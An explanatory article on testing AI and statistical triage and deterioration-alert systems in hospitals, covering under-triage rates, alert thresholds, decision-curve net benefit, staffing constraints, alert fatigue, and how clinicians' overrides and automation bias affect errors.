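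The researchers then let three clinicians and the models decide when they had enough information to make a judgment. On 50 conversations, the clinicians waited longer than the models and reached a kappa of about 0.9. The best model reached 0.295, GPT-5.5 reached 0.280, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.215. The models ran without extended reasoning, but in a separate comparison on the larger set, turning it on helped only one small model.

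The later turns did contain useful information. When Zhu and colleagues fed the facts from their conversations into a simple regression, its accuracy rose as the conversations went on, reaching 59% after ten rounds. The regression had an advantage because it had learned from past patients how that hospital assigns levels. Local examples may help language models too. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports that DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at a Hong Kong hospital rose from 54% to 80% when the model could look up local guidelines and 3,000 past cases. DeepSeek-V3 is now old, so these figures don't show how current models perform, but a hospital can repeat the comparison with a current one.

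### Ten thousand patients, and the most urgent level

Heerschap and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They compared their GPT-5.2 tool with a second tool, in which a statistical model chose the ESI level and a language model wrote the text. Both tools are meant for patients who have not yet reached hospital. Each tool chose a level for 10,030 past emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, using the case information without a conversation.

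| | GPT-5.2 tool | Statistical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Over-triaged | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Under-triaged | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Under-triaged, among 1,185 level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Under-triaged by two or more levels, among the same patients | 1.9% | 45.1% |

Level 1 patients made up 12% of the visits but about 60% of the GPT-5.2 tool's under-triage. The tool assigned nearly all of these under-triaged level 1 patients to level 2. For someone at home, both levels are reasons to get emergency care, though level 1 makes a stronger case for an ambulance. In a crowded department, a level 1 patient assigned to level 2 could wait instead of being treated at once. The fact that most of these patients were only one level too low also makes the result easier to reconcile with the psychiatric study, where the top level covered everyone who needed immediate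 assessment. If Heerschap and colleagues had merged levels 1 and 2, the GPT-5.2 tool would have missed only 1.9% of the level 1 patients.

Unlike the nurses, the tools had no vital signs and could not see the patient, so some of the disagreements are not errors given the information the tools had. All the patients were ill enough for admission, and only 43 had been at level 4 or 5, so the test can't show whether either tool could safely tell someone to stay at home.

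The statistical tool gave the same level in every repeated run but was the less accurate of the two, so consistency does not prove quality. A small expert review would also have missed the problem at level 1. Two critical-care doctors, who knew which tool they were rating, gave the GPT-5.2 tool's care recommendations an average of 5.35 out of 6, but only five of their 40 cases were at level 1.

### Using confidence to choose cases for review

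A hospital might let the model handle the cases in which it reports high confidence and send the rest to a nurse. This works only if the model reports low confidence when it makes dangerous errors. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a nurse who reviewed only the other answers, about 73 in total, would have found none of those emergencies.

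Zhu and colleagues asked models for a probability for each level of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), where level 1 is the most urgent. They counted an error as severe if the model chose level 4 or 5 for a patient whom the nurse had put at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when severely wrong, and a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person for review depends on that difference.

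But a hospital cannot work out from a lower average confidence how many errors would fall below its cut-off. Suppose a model makes 20 severe errors in 1,000 patients and a nurse reviews the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. If confidence were unrelated to error, the nurse would find about four of the errors by chance. If the nurse finds 12, the rule is helping, and each error found takes about 17 reviews. The other eight patients still go through without a review. The hospital has to measure both the reviews needed per error found and the number of errors missed on its own patients, and do the same for less extreme errors, such as a level 2 patient placed at level 3.

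Agreement between repeated runs, or between different models, does not reliably show that an urgency rating is correct. On the 217 AcuityBench cases that split emergency physicians, the models' repeated answers generally varied less than the physicians' opinions did. Srirag and colleagues found that the six models they tested agreed with one another more than with the correct level, so a second model may make the same mistake as the first.

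It is safer to select some cases for review using facts that don't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A nurse could check every patient who has high-risk vital signs or a type of complaint that the model handles badly. For the GPT-5.2 tool, that would include sudden neurological problems such as slurred speech or weakness on one side. The tool under-triaged 26.3% of patients with these problems, twice its overall rate.

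### A correct diagnosis is not a place in line

The best-known result in this field is about diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors the records of 79 emergency cases at Beth Israel Deaconess. At the triage stage, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or one very close to it, in 52 cases (65.8%), compared with 43 and 38 for the doctors. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. *Science* published the study in April 2026; according to Smithsonian Magazine, that version covers 76 patients. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the result is out of date as a measure of what current models can do.

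In the emergency experiment, the model and the doctors considered one patient at a time, from written notes, and named possible illnesses without ranking anyone. News coverage nevertheless presented this as a result about triage. Hoodline's headline was *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026), and Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* said that the model "could conduct real world triage". Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

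Suppose that of 100 older patients with sudden pain in the side, 95 have a kidney stone and five have a leaking aorta. Diagnosing a kidney stone every time would be right for 95 of them, but a nurse who can't yet tell which patients are which has to rank all 100 as urgently as a leaking aorta requires. For triage, whether a model lists the dangerous possibilities matters more than whether it names the most likely one. Brodeur and colleagues measured this on 18 teaching cases, where an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that doctors must not miss. That was not significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4.

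Heerschap and colleagues found that a tool can be better at naming an illness without being better at judging its urgency. On 12 cases of stroke, heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, their GPT-5.2 tool named the illness more often than the statistical tool. But the statistical tool's usual urgency level matched the nurse's in eight cases, compared with six for the GPT-5.2 tool. Twelve cases are too few to justify preferring either tool. Brodeur and colleagues' result suggests that triage notes contain clues that doctors miss, so a model's list of possible illnesses might prompt a nurse to reconsider a patient's urgency level. A separate study would have to test whether this moves the right patients forward.

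### A test protocol

Three of the emergency tests described here rely largely or entirely on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital, and the diagnosis study used patients from the same hospital. Any other hospital has to run its own test, which could follow these steps.

1. **Fix the configuration.** Record the model version, the instructions, the settings and any documents the model can look up. A change to any of them makes it a different system. Test it in the form staff or patients will use, including the conversation if there is one.

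2. **Use real local cases.** Wong's method is a good one to copy. The hospital chose one day at random from each month of 2023 and sampled 20 cases from it. Two senior nurses labelled each case without seeing the original level or anything that happened after triage, and a third settled disagreements. The sample should include extra patients from the most urgent levels. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente gave level 1 to only 0.6% of adults, so 236 randomly chosen visits there would include one or two. Measuring an under-triage rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 urgent patients.

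3. **Repeat the runs and count each one.** Linzmayer and colleagues scored each model on its most common answer out of five, but a real patient usually gets one answer. If a model gives a patient the wrong level in 15% of runs, five runs will all be right 44% of the time, while 20 runs will all be right only 4% of the time.

4. **Change the wording, then change a fact.** Spread the 20 runs over several versions of each case: short and long, from the patient and from a relative, with spelling mistakes, and with a friend's remark that it is probably nothing. The level should stay the same. Then change one fact that ought to alter the level, such as an oxygen saturation of 88% instead of 97%, and place it late in the conversation. A model that has fixed on the opening complaint will fail this part.

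5. **Weight the errors by the harm they could do.** Accuracy and kappa treat over-triage and under-triage alike. If clinicians decide that one under-triaged patient is as bad as five over-triaged ones, GPT-5.4 in AcuityBench scores 14.2 + 5 × 8.5 = 56.7 harm points per 100 cases when it picks a level and 4.9 + 5 × 17.8 = 93.9 when it replies in conversation, with the same accuracy. Errors of two or more levels should carry extra weight, and the clinicians should set the weights before they see any results.

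6. **Retest at every version change.** In the psychiatric study, the newer Gemini Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than the older one but missed one more of the 28 emergencies. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate and caught two more. The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same unpublished cases and count the patients whose result changed. If the new version catches 12 emergencies that the old one missed but misses five that the old one caught, the standard test statistic is (12 − 5) / √(12 + 5) = 1.7. This is below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the improvement could be chance. Clinicians should also read the five new misses individually, because they may have something in common.

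A new version that passes the retest still needs a silent run on live patients. The contract should guarantee notice of updates and enough time with the old version to finish the retest. If the vendor withdraws the old version sooner, the hospital should switch the tool off until the new one has passed.

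## Choosing the alert threshold when staff and beds are limited

A silent test shows a hospital the sensitivity and number of alerts at each possible threshold, but the hospital still has to choose one. The choice depends on how much a prompt visit helps a patient who is really ill, and on how much everyone else loses when staff visit a patient who is not. Copying another hospital's threshold won't work, because four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to reach the same sensitivity with the second Epic Sepsis Model.

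### The threshold for one patient

Take a single patient, and a team that has nothing else to do. Let p be the patient's risk of deterioration, B the benefit of escalating care for someone who is about to deteriorate, and C the cost of escalating it for someone who isn't. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the team should go if

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

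*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a disease. Nobody has to estimate B and C separately, because the threshold depends only on their ratio. If clinicians would accept nine wasted visits to reach one ill patient in time, B is nine times C and the threshold is 10%.

The rule can also be used to work out the trade-off that an existing threshold implies. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which raises an alert when a ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. A risk of 8% means odds of 92 to 8 against, so a hospital using this threshold in effect accepts up to 11.5 false alerts for each true one.

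B measures the difference the response makes, which can be small even when the illness is serious. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a heart-attack risk of 10% or more. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if the ward nurse would have called a doctor 20 minutes later anyway, an alert adds little and its threshold should be higher.

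The rule requires a probability. If the system produces another kind of score, the hospital can use data from its silent trial to find how often patients with each score later deteriorated.

### The price of a lower threshold

eCARTv5 is a version of eCART, the commercial score that did best in the Yale comparison. It gives ward patients a score from 0 to 100. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested it on the records of 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals, counting a score as correct if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells it. They report results at two thresholds, and at the two usual thresholds for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS).

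| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Flags per 100 scores that precede deterioration | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5, 97 or more | 38.6% | 14.2% | 272 | 5 hours |
| eCARTv5, 93 or more | 51.8% | 9.0% | 576 | 16 hours |
| NEWS, 7 or more | 28.0% | 9.9% | 283 | 3 hours |
| NEWS, 5 or more | 49.7% | 5.4% | 920 | 17 hours |

The number of flags per score that precedes a deterioration is the sensitivity divided by the positive predictive value (PPV). Lowering the eCARTv5 threshold from 97 to 93 catches about 13 more of every 100 such scores. It also adds about 304 flags in total, or about 23 for each extra correct one.

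The PPV of 9.0% averages the flags at 97 and above with those from 93 up to 97, which are right only 4.3% of the time. Clinicians who would accept 15 false flags for each true one might choose the lower threshold because a PPV of 9.0% means about 10 false flags for each true one. But lowering the threshold adds 22 false flags for each additional true one.

These are counts of scores, not patients. The study included 132.9 million scores, with a median of 46 per stay, so the 13 extra correct flags could come from anywhere between one and 13 patients. Some of those flags will belong to patients who reach 97 a few hours later, and for them the lower threshold only gives an earlier warning. The 304 extra flags may also include many repeats, some of which muting would remove. Before planning staffing, a hospital has to recount the figures as patients and as alerts that staff would receive.

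### Net benefit

Decision-curve analysis puts the benefit of true flags and the cost of false ones into a single number, the net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

Prevalence is the share of patients who are ill, and w is the odds at the chosen risk threshold, which equals C/B. At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9, so nine false flags cancel one true flag.

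The hypothetical system in the first section flagged 18 of 30 ill patients and 97 of 970 others. The table compares its net benefit, in true positives per 1,000 patients, with that of flagging everyone.

| Risk threshold | False flags worth one true flag | Using the system | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 5% | 19 | 12.9 | −21.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.2 | −77.8 |
| 20% | 4 | −6.3 | −212.5 |

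Flagging nobody always scores 0, so at a risk threshold of 10%, the system is worth as much as one that found 7.2 ill patients and raised no false flags. At 20%, the hospital would do better to switch it off, although its AUROC hasn't changed. Switching it off is better whenever the risk threshold is above the system's PPV, which is about 16% here.

Every row of the table uses the same 115 flags. When a model predicts probabilities, researchers move its cut-off along with the risk threshold and plot the results as a curve. Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest net benefit across the range of thresholds that clinicians find reasonable. Unlike the AUROC, net benefit also depends on calibration, because a model that understated everyone's risk would leave ill patients below the threshold.

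### When the team is full

At a threshold of 1%, flagging all 1,000 patients has the highest net benefit, but no team could visit them all. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) therefore calculate "realized net benefit", the net benefit a hospital can achieve with the staff and beds it has.

Suppose the team can visit only 40 of the 115 flagged patients. If the alerts don't show who is at higher risk, the team will find on average 6.3 of the 18 ill patients, and the net benefit at a threshold of 10% will fall from 7.2 to 2.5. If the team can see the scores and visits the highest-scoring patients first, it might find 11 ill patients in its 40 visits. The net benefit would then be 7.8, slightly more than from visiting all 115, because fewer than 10% of the other 75 patients were ill.

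A team that can make k visits should therefore start with the highest-risk patient and work down the list. It should stop after k patients, or earlier on a quiet day if the next patient's risk is below the single-patient threshold, C/(B + C). On a busy day the team runs out of visits before it reaches that threshold, so the k-th patient's risk becomes the cutoff.

Being busy also raises the cost of each visit, because somebody else waits. If the delay does an expected harm D to the other patients, whether or not the visit was needed, the team should go only if

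pB > (1 − p)C + D, or p > (C + D) / (B + C).

With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 10% when nobody is waiting. It rises to 20% if D is 1. The patient's score and triage level don't change, because their own risk hasn't changed.

A short queue shows where D comes from. The review *Emergency critical care* cites a Portuguese study in which a rapid-response team spent a median of 35 minutes at each bedside. Suppose three ward patients cross a low threshold at 2:00 p.m., each with a 4% risk, and none of them is deteriorating. At 2:05 a fourth patient, who is seriously ill, crosses it with a 40% risk. There is one team, and we ignore walking time.

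| How the hospital handles alerts | Team reaches the fourth patient | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, visits in order of arrival | 3:45 p.m. | 100 minutes |
| Low threshold, highest risk next | 2:35 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| Higher threshold, only the fourth patient flagged | 2:05 p.m. | None |

Sorting the queue by risk removes 70 of the 100 minutes of waiting without changing the threshold, but the team can do it only if each alert shows the risk, and it wouldn't help if all four patients had the same score. The higher threshold removes the whole wait but creates a risk to patients that the team can't see at 2:00 p.m. There is around an 11.5% chance that at least one of the three patients with a 4% risk is about to deteriorate, and nobody would be on the way to that patient.

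#### Beds

A bed is a harder limit than a team's time, because one patient may occupy it for days. Singh and colleagues use the example of a hospital with three free intensive-care beds. A fourth patient can't have one, however high their risk. If the hospital can convert surgical beds, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive then does more harm because it also takes a bed from surgery. They would reserve the converted beds for patients at very high risk, so the threshold for the fourth bed is higher than for the first three.

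Ouyang, Argon and Ziya point out in *Allocation of ICU Beds in Periods of High Demand* that giving each bed to the patient who would gain the most from it is not always best, because that patient may need a long stay. For example, ten days of intensive care might raise one patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. If the same bed instead went to five patients who each needed two days and gained 10 points, their combined gain would be 50. Escobar and researchers at Columbia University raise the related concern that moving high-risk patients to intensive care before they deteriorate could help each patient but fill the unit.

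#### Evidence that other patients lose out

There is little direct evidence that pulling staff away from other work harms patients. The Concord Medical Emergency Team Incidents Study Investigators (2014), in *Incidents resulting from staff leaving normal duties*, carried out 1,490 structured interviews over six months with staff who had left other work to attend emergency calls at a 650-bed hospital in Sydney. The interviews followed reports of problems such as late medication. *Emergency callout frustrations* (Colyer, 2014) reports that the calls significantly disrupted the staff's normal work but caused no major harm to patients. Interviews are more likely to reveal a late dose of medicine than a subtle decline in a patient whom nobody was watching.

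Kaiser Permanente checked whether its alert system harmed patients who never triggered an alert. In 504,889 such hospitalizations, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 0.97 times as high when the system was running as when it was not (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). These patients were discharged very slightly more slowly. The results are reassuring, but Kaiser Permanente had staffed the programme generously. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US government's healthcare quality agency, AHRQ, each hospital dedicated 4.2 full-time nursing posts to the programme, enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock with 40-hour weeks. A hospital that adds alerts but no nurses can't assume that its other patients will be as safe.

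### A projection for emergency departments

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same trade-off for AI-assisted triage. The review covers 27 studies, including the four behind the pooled AUROC of 0.874 given earlier. For every 10,000 emergency visits, it projects 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations. That is about one to ten more false escalations for each extra case found, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. Most clinicians would probably accept even the higher ratio.

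But the reviewers calculated these effects by applying sensitivities and specificities from a handful of studies to 10,000 hypothetical visits. Nobody observed them in a working department. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10%. In a department where it was 1% instead of 5%, the same gain in sensitivity would add a fifth as many detected cases, and the number of false escalations would hardly change.

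The calculation also assigns the same harm to every false escalation. In the queue above, the first unnecessary visit delays the fourth patient by 30 minutes and each of the next two adds 35, but without that patient all three would have been nearly harmless. The underlying studies are weak too. Of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review, the reviewers judged one to have a low risk of bias, seven an unclear risk and six a high one. A hospital can use the method with its own figures, but it shouldn't put the published figures in a business case.

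### When staff stop responding

So far we have assumed that staff respond to every alert. Escobar discusses an earlier trial of an automated version of NEWS in which frontline nurses, frustrated by the number of alerts, largely ignored the score. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. Rates of intensive-care admission and death did not change in the trial.

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that much of the burden comes from repeated alerts about patients who are abnormal but stable. It also matters whether staff know the patient. In *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*, a nurse covering for colleagues describes getting alerts about unfamiliar patients and doing "the bare minimum". Those patients were at home, but a hospital nurse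 covering two wards at night is in a similar position.

Alert fatigue can cancel the gain from a lower threshold. At a threshold of 97, eCARTv5 catches 38.6% of the scores that precede deterioration, and at 93 it catches 51.8%. If the extra alerts lowered the staff's response rate by a quarter, the two thresholds would lead to about the same number of useful responses, but the lower one would interrupt staff twice as often. The silent test can't measure this because nobody sees the alerts. Once the system is live, the hospital has to record how often staff respond and raise the threshold if the rate drops.

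### A separate threshold for each response

A hospital has options between sending a team and doing nothing. Responses that use fewer resources justify lower thresholds, because C is smaller. The figures below are only an example, and clinicians would have to agree on their own figures.

| Response | False alerts accepted for one true alert | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Put the patient on a watch list | 99 | 1% |
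| Have a nurse check the patient | 24 | 4% |
| Send the rapid-response team | 9 | 10% |

A hospital in Wigan, in north-west England, built a model with two levels of alert. Joshi and colleagues, who work there, suggest closer monitoring after an amber alert and emergency intervention after a red one. A threshold of about 20 would have matched the performance of a NEWS2 score of 7, but they rejected it because it would have produced too many alerts. They set amber at 50 and red at 80, and tested both on 2,625 live patients, of whom 86 deteriorated.

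| Alert | PPV, first three months | Sensitivity, first three months | PPV, extended test | Sensitivity, extended test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 14% | 39% | 12% |
| Amber | 45% | 20% | 29% | 17% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 16% | 38% | 11% | 32% |

In the extended test, which ran to September 2025 and covered 11,048 patients, the PPV of a red alert fell by a third but stayed well above that of NEWS2. The researchers call the model's performance stable over this test. The model's low sensitivity is a bigger limitation. A red alert is a good reason to hurry, but its absence provides almost no information, so the hospital still needs NEWS2 or something like it to catch the patients the model misses.

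Kaiser Permanente's model rescores ward patients every hour, but ward staff don't see the results. Instead, a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's record after each alert and, if it confirms the concern, contacts the rapid-response nurse. That nurse assesses the patient and speaks to the doctor, who decides whether to move the patient to intensive care, call for palliative care or do something else. The rapid-response nurse has three hours to act, which is reasonable when the model predicts 12 hours ahead but would be far too slow for a patient who needs help immediately.

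The threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. In a hospital with 350 ward patients, that is ten alerts a day, which would take less than six hours of visits at 35 minutes each, even if the remote nurse dismissed none. But at this threshold the model catches only 49% of deteriorations. Escobar acknowledges that sharing remote nurses among 21 hospitals saves money and that many other hospitals couldn't do the same.

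Reading a patient's record is quicker than a visit, so checking records first can save staff time even if nurses make some mistakes. Suppose a nurse spends ten minutes on the record of each of the 115 flagged patients and correctly dismisses 60 of the 97 false flags, but also dismisses one of the 18 ill patients. The team makes 54 visits instead of 115, and nearly a third of them are to ill patients. Total staff time falls from 67 hours to about 51. But the hospital misses one more ill patient, so it should audit the alerts that nurses dismiss as well as those they pass on.

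### Checking low-ranked patients again

Any threshold leaves some ill patients below it, and raising it to limit the team's workload leaves more. Reassessing patients at fixed intervals limits how long these patients go unnoticed. If staff measure a patient's vital signs every 12 hours and a decline can start at any time, they will find it after six hours on average and 12 at most. Measuring every four hours cuts the average to two hours.

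On a ward with 30 patients, measuring everyone every four hours instead of every 12 means 180 sets of measurements a day instead of 60. At five minutes each, the extra sets take ten hours of nursing time a day. In *Hospital nurses and physicians' experiences practicing patient safety work*, ward nurses describe how hard it is to fit in repeat scores for patients with a low NEWS when the ward is busy and other patients are more fragile. Shortening the interval for everyone takes time from the sickest patients, just as a low alert threshold does.

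To limit the extra work, a ward could shorten the interval between checks only for patients just below the threshold and for groups whose illness the score tends to miss, since one threshold can work differently at different ages. If six of the 30 patients moved from 12-hourly to four-hourly checks, the extra work would be two hours a day. In a waiting room, a nurse could similarly recheck the level 3 patients with the highest risk every half hour and the others less often.

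Automatic rescoring cannot replace these checks. When eCARTv5 has no new reading, it uses the most recent one, and it discards old values only for lactate and blood gases, after 24 hours. A reassuring score at noon may therefore be based on pulse and breathing measurements from 8 a.m.

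## Clinicians correcting the ranking, and failing to

A nurse at the bedside may notice grey skin or new confusion that a score based on four-hour-old readings doesn't reflect. This is one reason hospitals let clinicians override these systems. Regulators also rely on people to catch errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight, but Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) point out in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that it does not examine how AI changes the overseers' judgement. Letting clinicians override a system protects patients only if they do so when it is wrong and accept its ranking when it is right.

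### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two hospitals use the same triage tool. At each one, the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and nurses override 80. Both hospitals report an override rate of 8%.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that fix wrong advice | 60 | 10 |
| Overrides that spoil right advice | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong advice that nurses accept | 40 | 90 |
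| **Errors left** | **60** | **160** |

The remaining errors are the original 100, minus those the nurses fix, plus those they create. Overriding cuts the total to 60 at hospital X but raises it to 160 at hospital Y. Nurses who overrode 80 recommendations at random would catch about eight wrong ones and leave about 164 errors, so the nurses at hospital Y do little better than chance. The table slightly understates the remaining errors, because it assumes that a nurse who rejects a wrong level always chooses the right one.

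Whether overriding helps depends on the system as well as the nurses. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong recommendations that nurses override, and f the share of right ones that they override. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently e > f / (c + f).

At hospital X, nurses fix 60% of the system's errors and wrongly change 2.2% of its correct rankings (20 of 900), so their overrides reduce total errors as long as the system is wrong more than about 3.6% of the time. If the vendor cut the system's error rate to 2% and the nurses kept overriding at the same rates, they would fix 12 errors per 1,000 patients and create about 22, leaving 30 errors instead of 20.

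That count treats all errors alike. If the 12 were seriously ill patients ranked too low and the 22 were stable patients moved up a level, many clinicians would be happy with the exchange. A hospital therefore has to count overrides that raise a patient's rank separately from those that lower it.

Someone also has to decide which overrides were right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a method that could be adapted for triage. The researchers drew a stratified random sample of medication alerts, read the patients' records, and judged whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were appropriate. A triage audit should sample accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because the accepted ones include the errors that nobody noticed. In a sample of 300 accepted recommendations, reviewers would find about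 13 wrong ones at hospital X and 29 at hospital Y.

Agreement rates have the same weakness as override rates. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports 76% to 92% agreement between AI triage and expert nurses, but this doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. If nurses see the AI's recommendation before they decide, agreement will also rise when they stop checking it.

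### Nurses with misleading predictions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Morey and colleagues, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how strongly AI predictions influence nurses' assessments. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. In a remote-monitoring task, each participant looked at ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10.

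For each case, participants saw a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions: the display alone, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

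Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with no AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages are changes in a performance measure built from the ratings, so they can't be converted into a number of missed emergencies.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the two should have been able to make up for each other's mistakes. But when the algorithm was wrong about an easy case, the nurses tended to be wrong too. Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. They think the prediction changed how participants read the data, and don't attribute the failure to laziness or to participants deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

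Explanations helped very little. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had similar but weaker benefits and harms than predictions. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, found that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor advice, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). A nurse using the triage tool that shows a short reason for each recommendation may therefore read the reason and still not notice that the level is wrong.

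A good average can hide this problem. Suppose a tool gives excellent predictions for nine patients in ten and badly misleading ones for the tenth. If we take the middle of each range, nurses' performance would rise by 60% for the nine and fall by 108% for the tenth, an average gain of about 43%. This is a rough estimate because most real predictions fall between these extremes. A hospital that looked only at the average would be pleased with the tool, even though nurses would have assessed one patient in ten much better without it.

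Only 12 of the experiment's 462 participants were licensed nurses, and all of them judged patients on a screen, one at a time, without being able to examine anyone. Practising nurses might be better at resisting bad advice. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but an experiment by Kücking and colleagues found that people with longer work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes that experiment, in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would take someone from 50% right to 91%, while wrong advice made participants less accurate.

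### Trained doctors with planted errors

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

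Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Because these averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice, the loss in the other three was probably about twice as large.

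The trial had no group that worked without AI. The 14-point difference is therefore between physicians given flawed advice and those given good advice, and whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone can't be known from this trial. Everyone had also taken the course, so it may have reduced the damage from flawed advice without eliminating it.

The trial was also about diagnosis, and the researchers didn't ask the physicians to rank patients. A doctor who mistakes pneumonia for heart failure may still send the patient straight to a treatment room.

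Tajima tries to work out how accurate a system has to be before automation bias stops mattering much. The model is

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy),

where reliance is the share of the system's advice that the clinician follows. For a novice with a complex task, the model requires an accuracy of at least 89% to keep errors below 10%. Tajima calls such thresholds illustrative, with good reason, since the data on reliance came from members of the public using software to predict the outcome of speed dates. The formula also leaves out half the problem. A nurse who ignored every recommendation would have a reliance of zero and, according to the model, would never make an error.

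### Dismissing alerts that were right

People also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The best field evidence on how clinicians treat urgent alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model built at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers its use at five hospitals in and around Maryland from April 2018 to March 2020.

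TREWS shows its alert as an icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record, without interrupting anyone. A doctor or other senior clinician can open the alert, see the reason for it, and record whether the patient has sepsis at that moment. The system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, including 82% of the 9,805 with sepsis. Clinicians entered a judgement for 89% of the flagged visits, and for 73% they did so within three hours.

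Henry and colleagues give enough figures to reconstruct approximately how those judgements compared with a later computer review of the records.

| Clinician's judgement | Sepsis in the records | No sepsis in the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| **Total** | **about 7,600** | **about 20,600** | **28,243** |

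If clinicians had accepted every alert, they would have made about 20,600 errors. Using their own judgement, they made about 7,500, so overriding alerts removed almost two-thirds of the errors. About 87% of their dismissals were right, compared with 73% if they had dismissed alerts at random.

But they also dismissed the alerts of about 2,200 patients with sepsis, or one for every seven false alerts they dismissed. A hospital willing to accept nine false alerts to find one true case would consider seven too few to justify dismissing a true alert.

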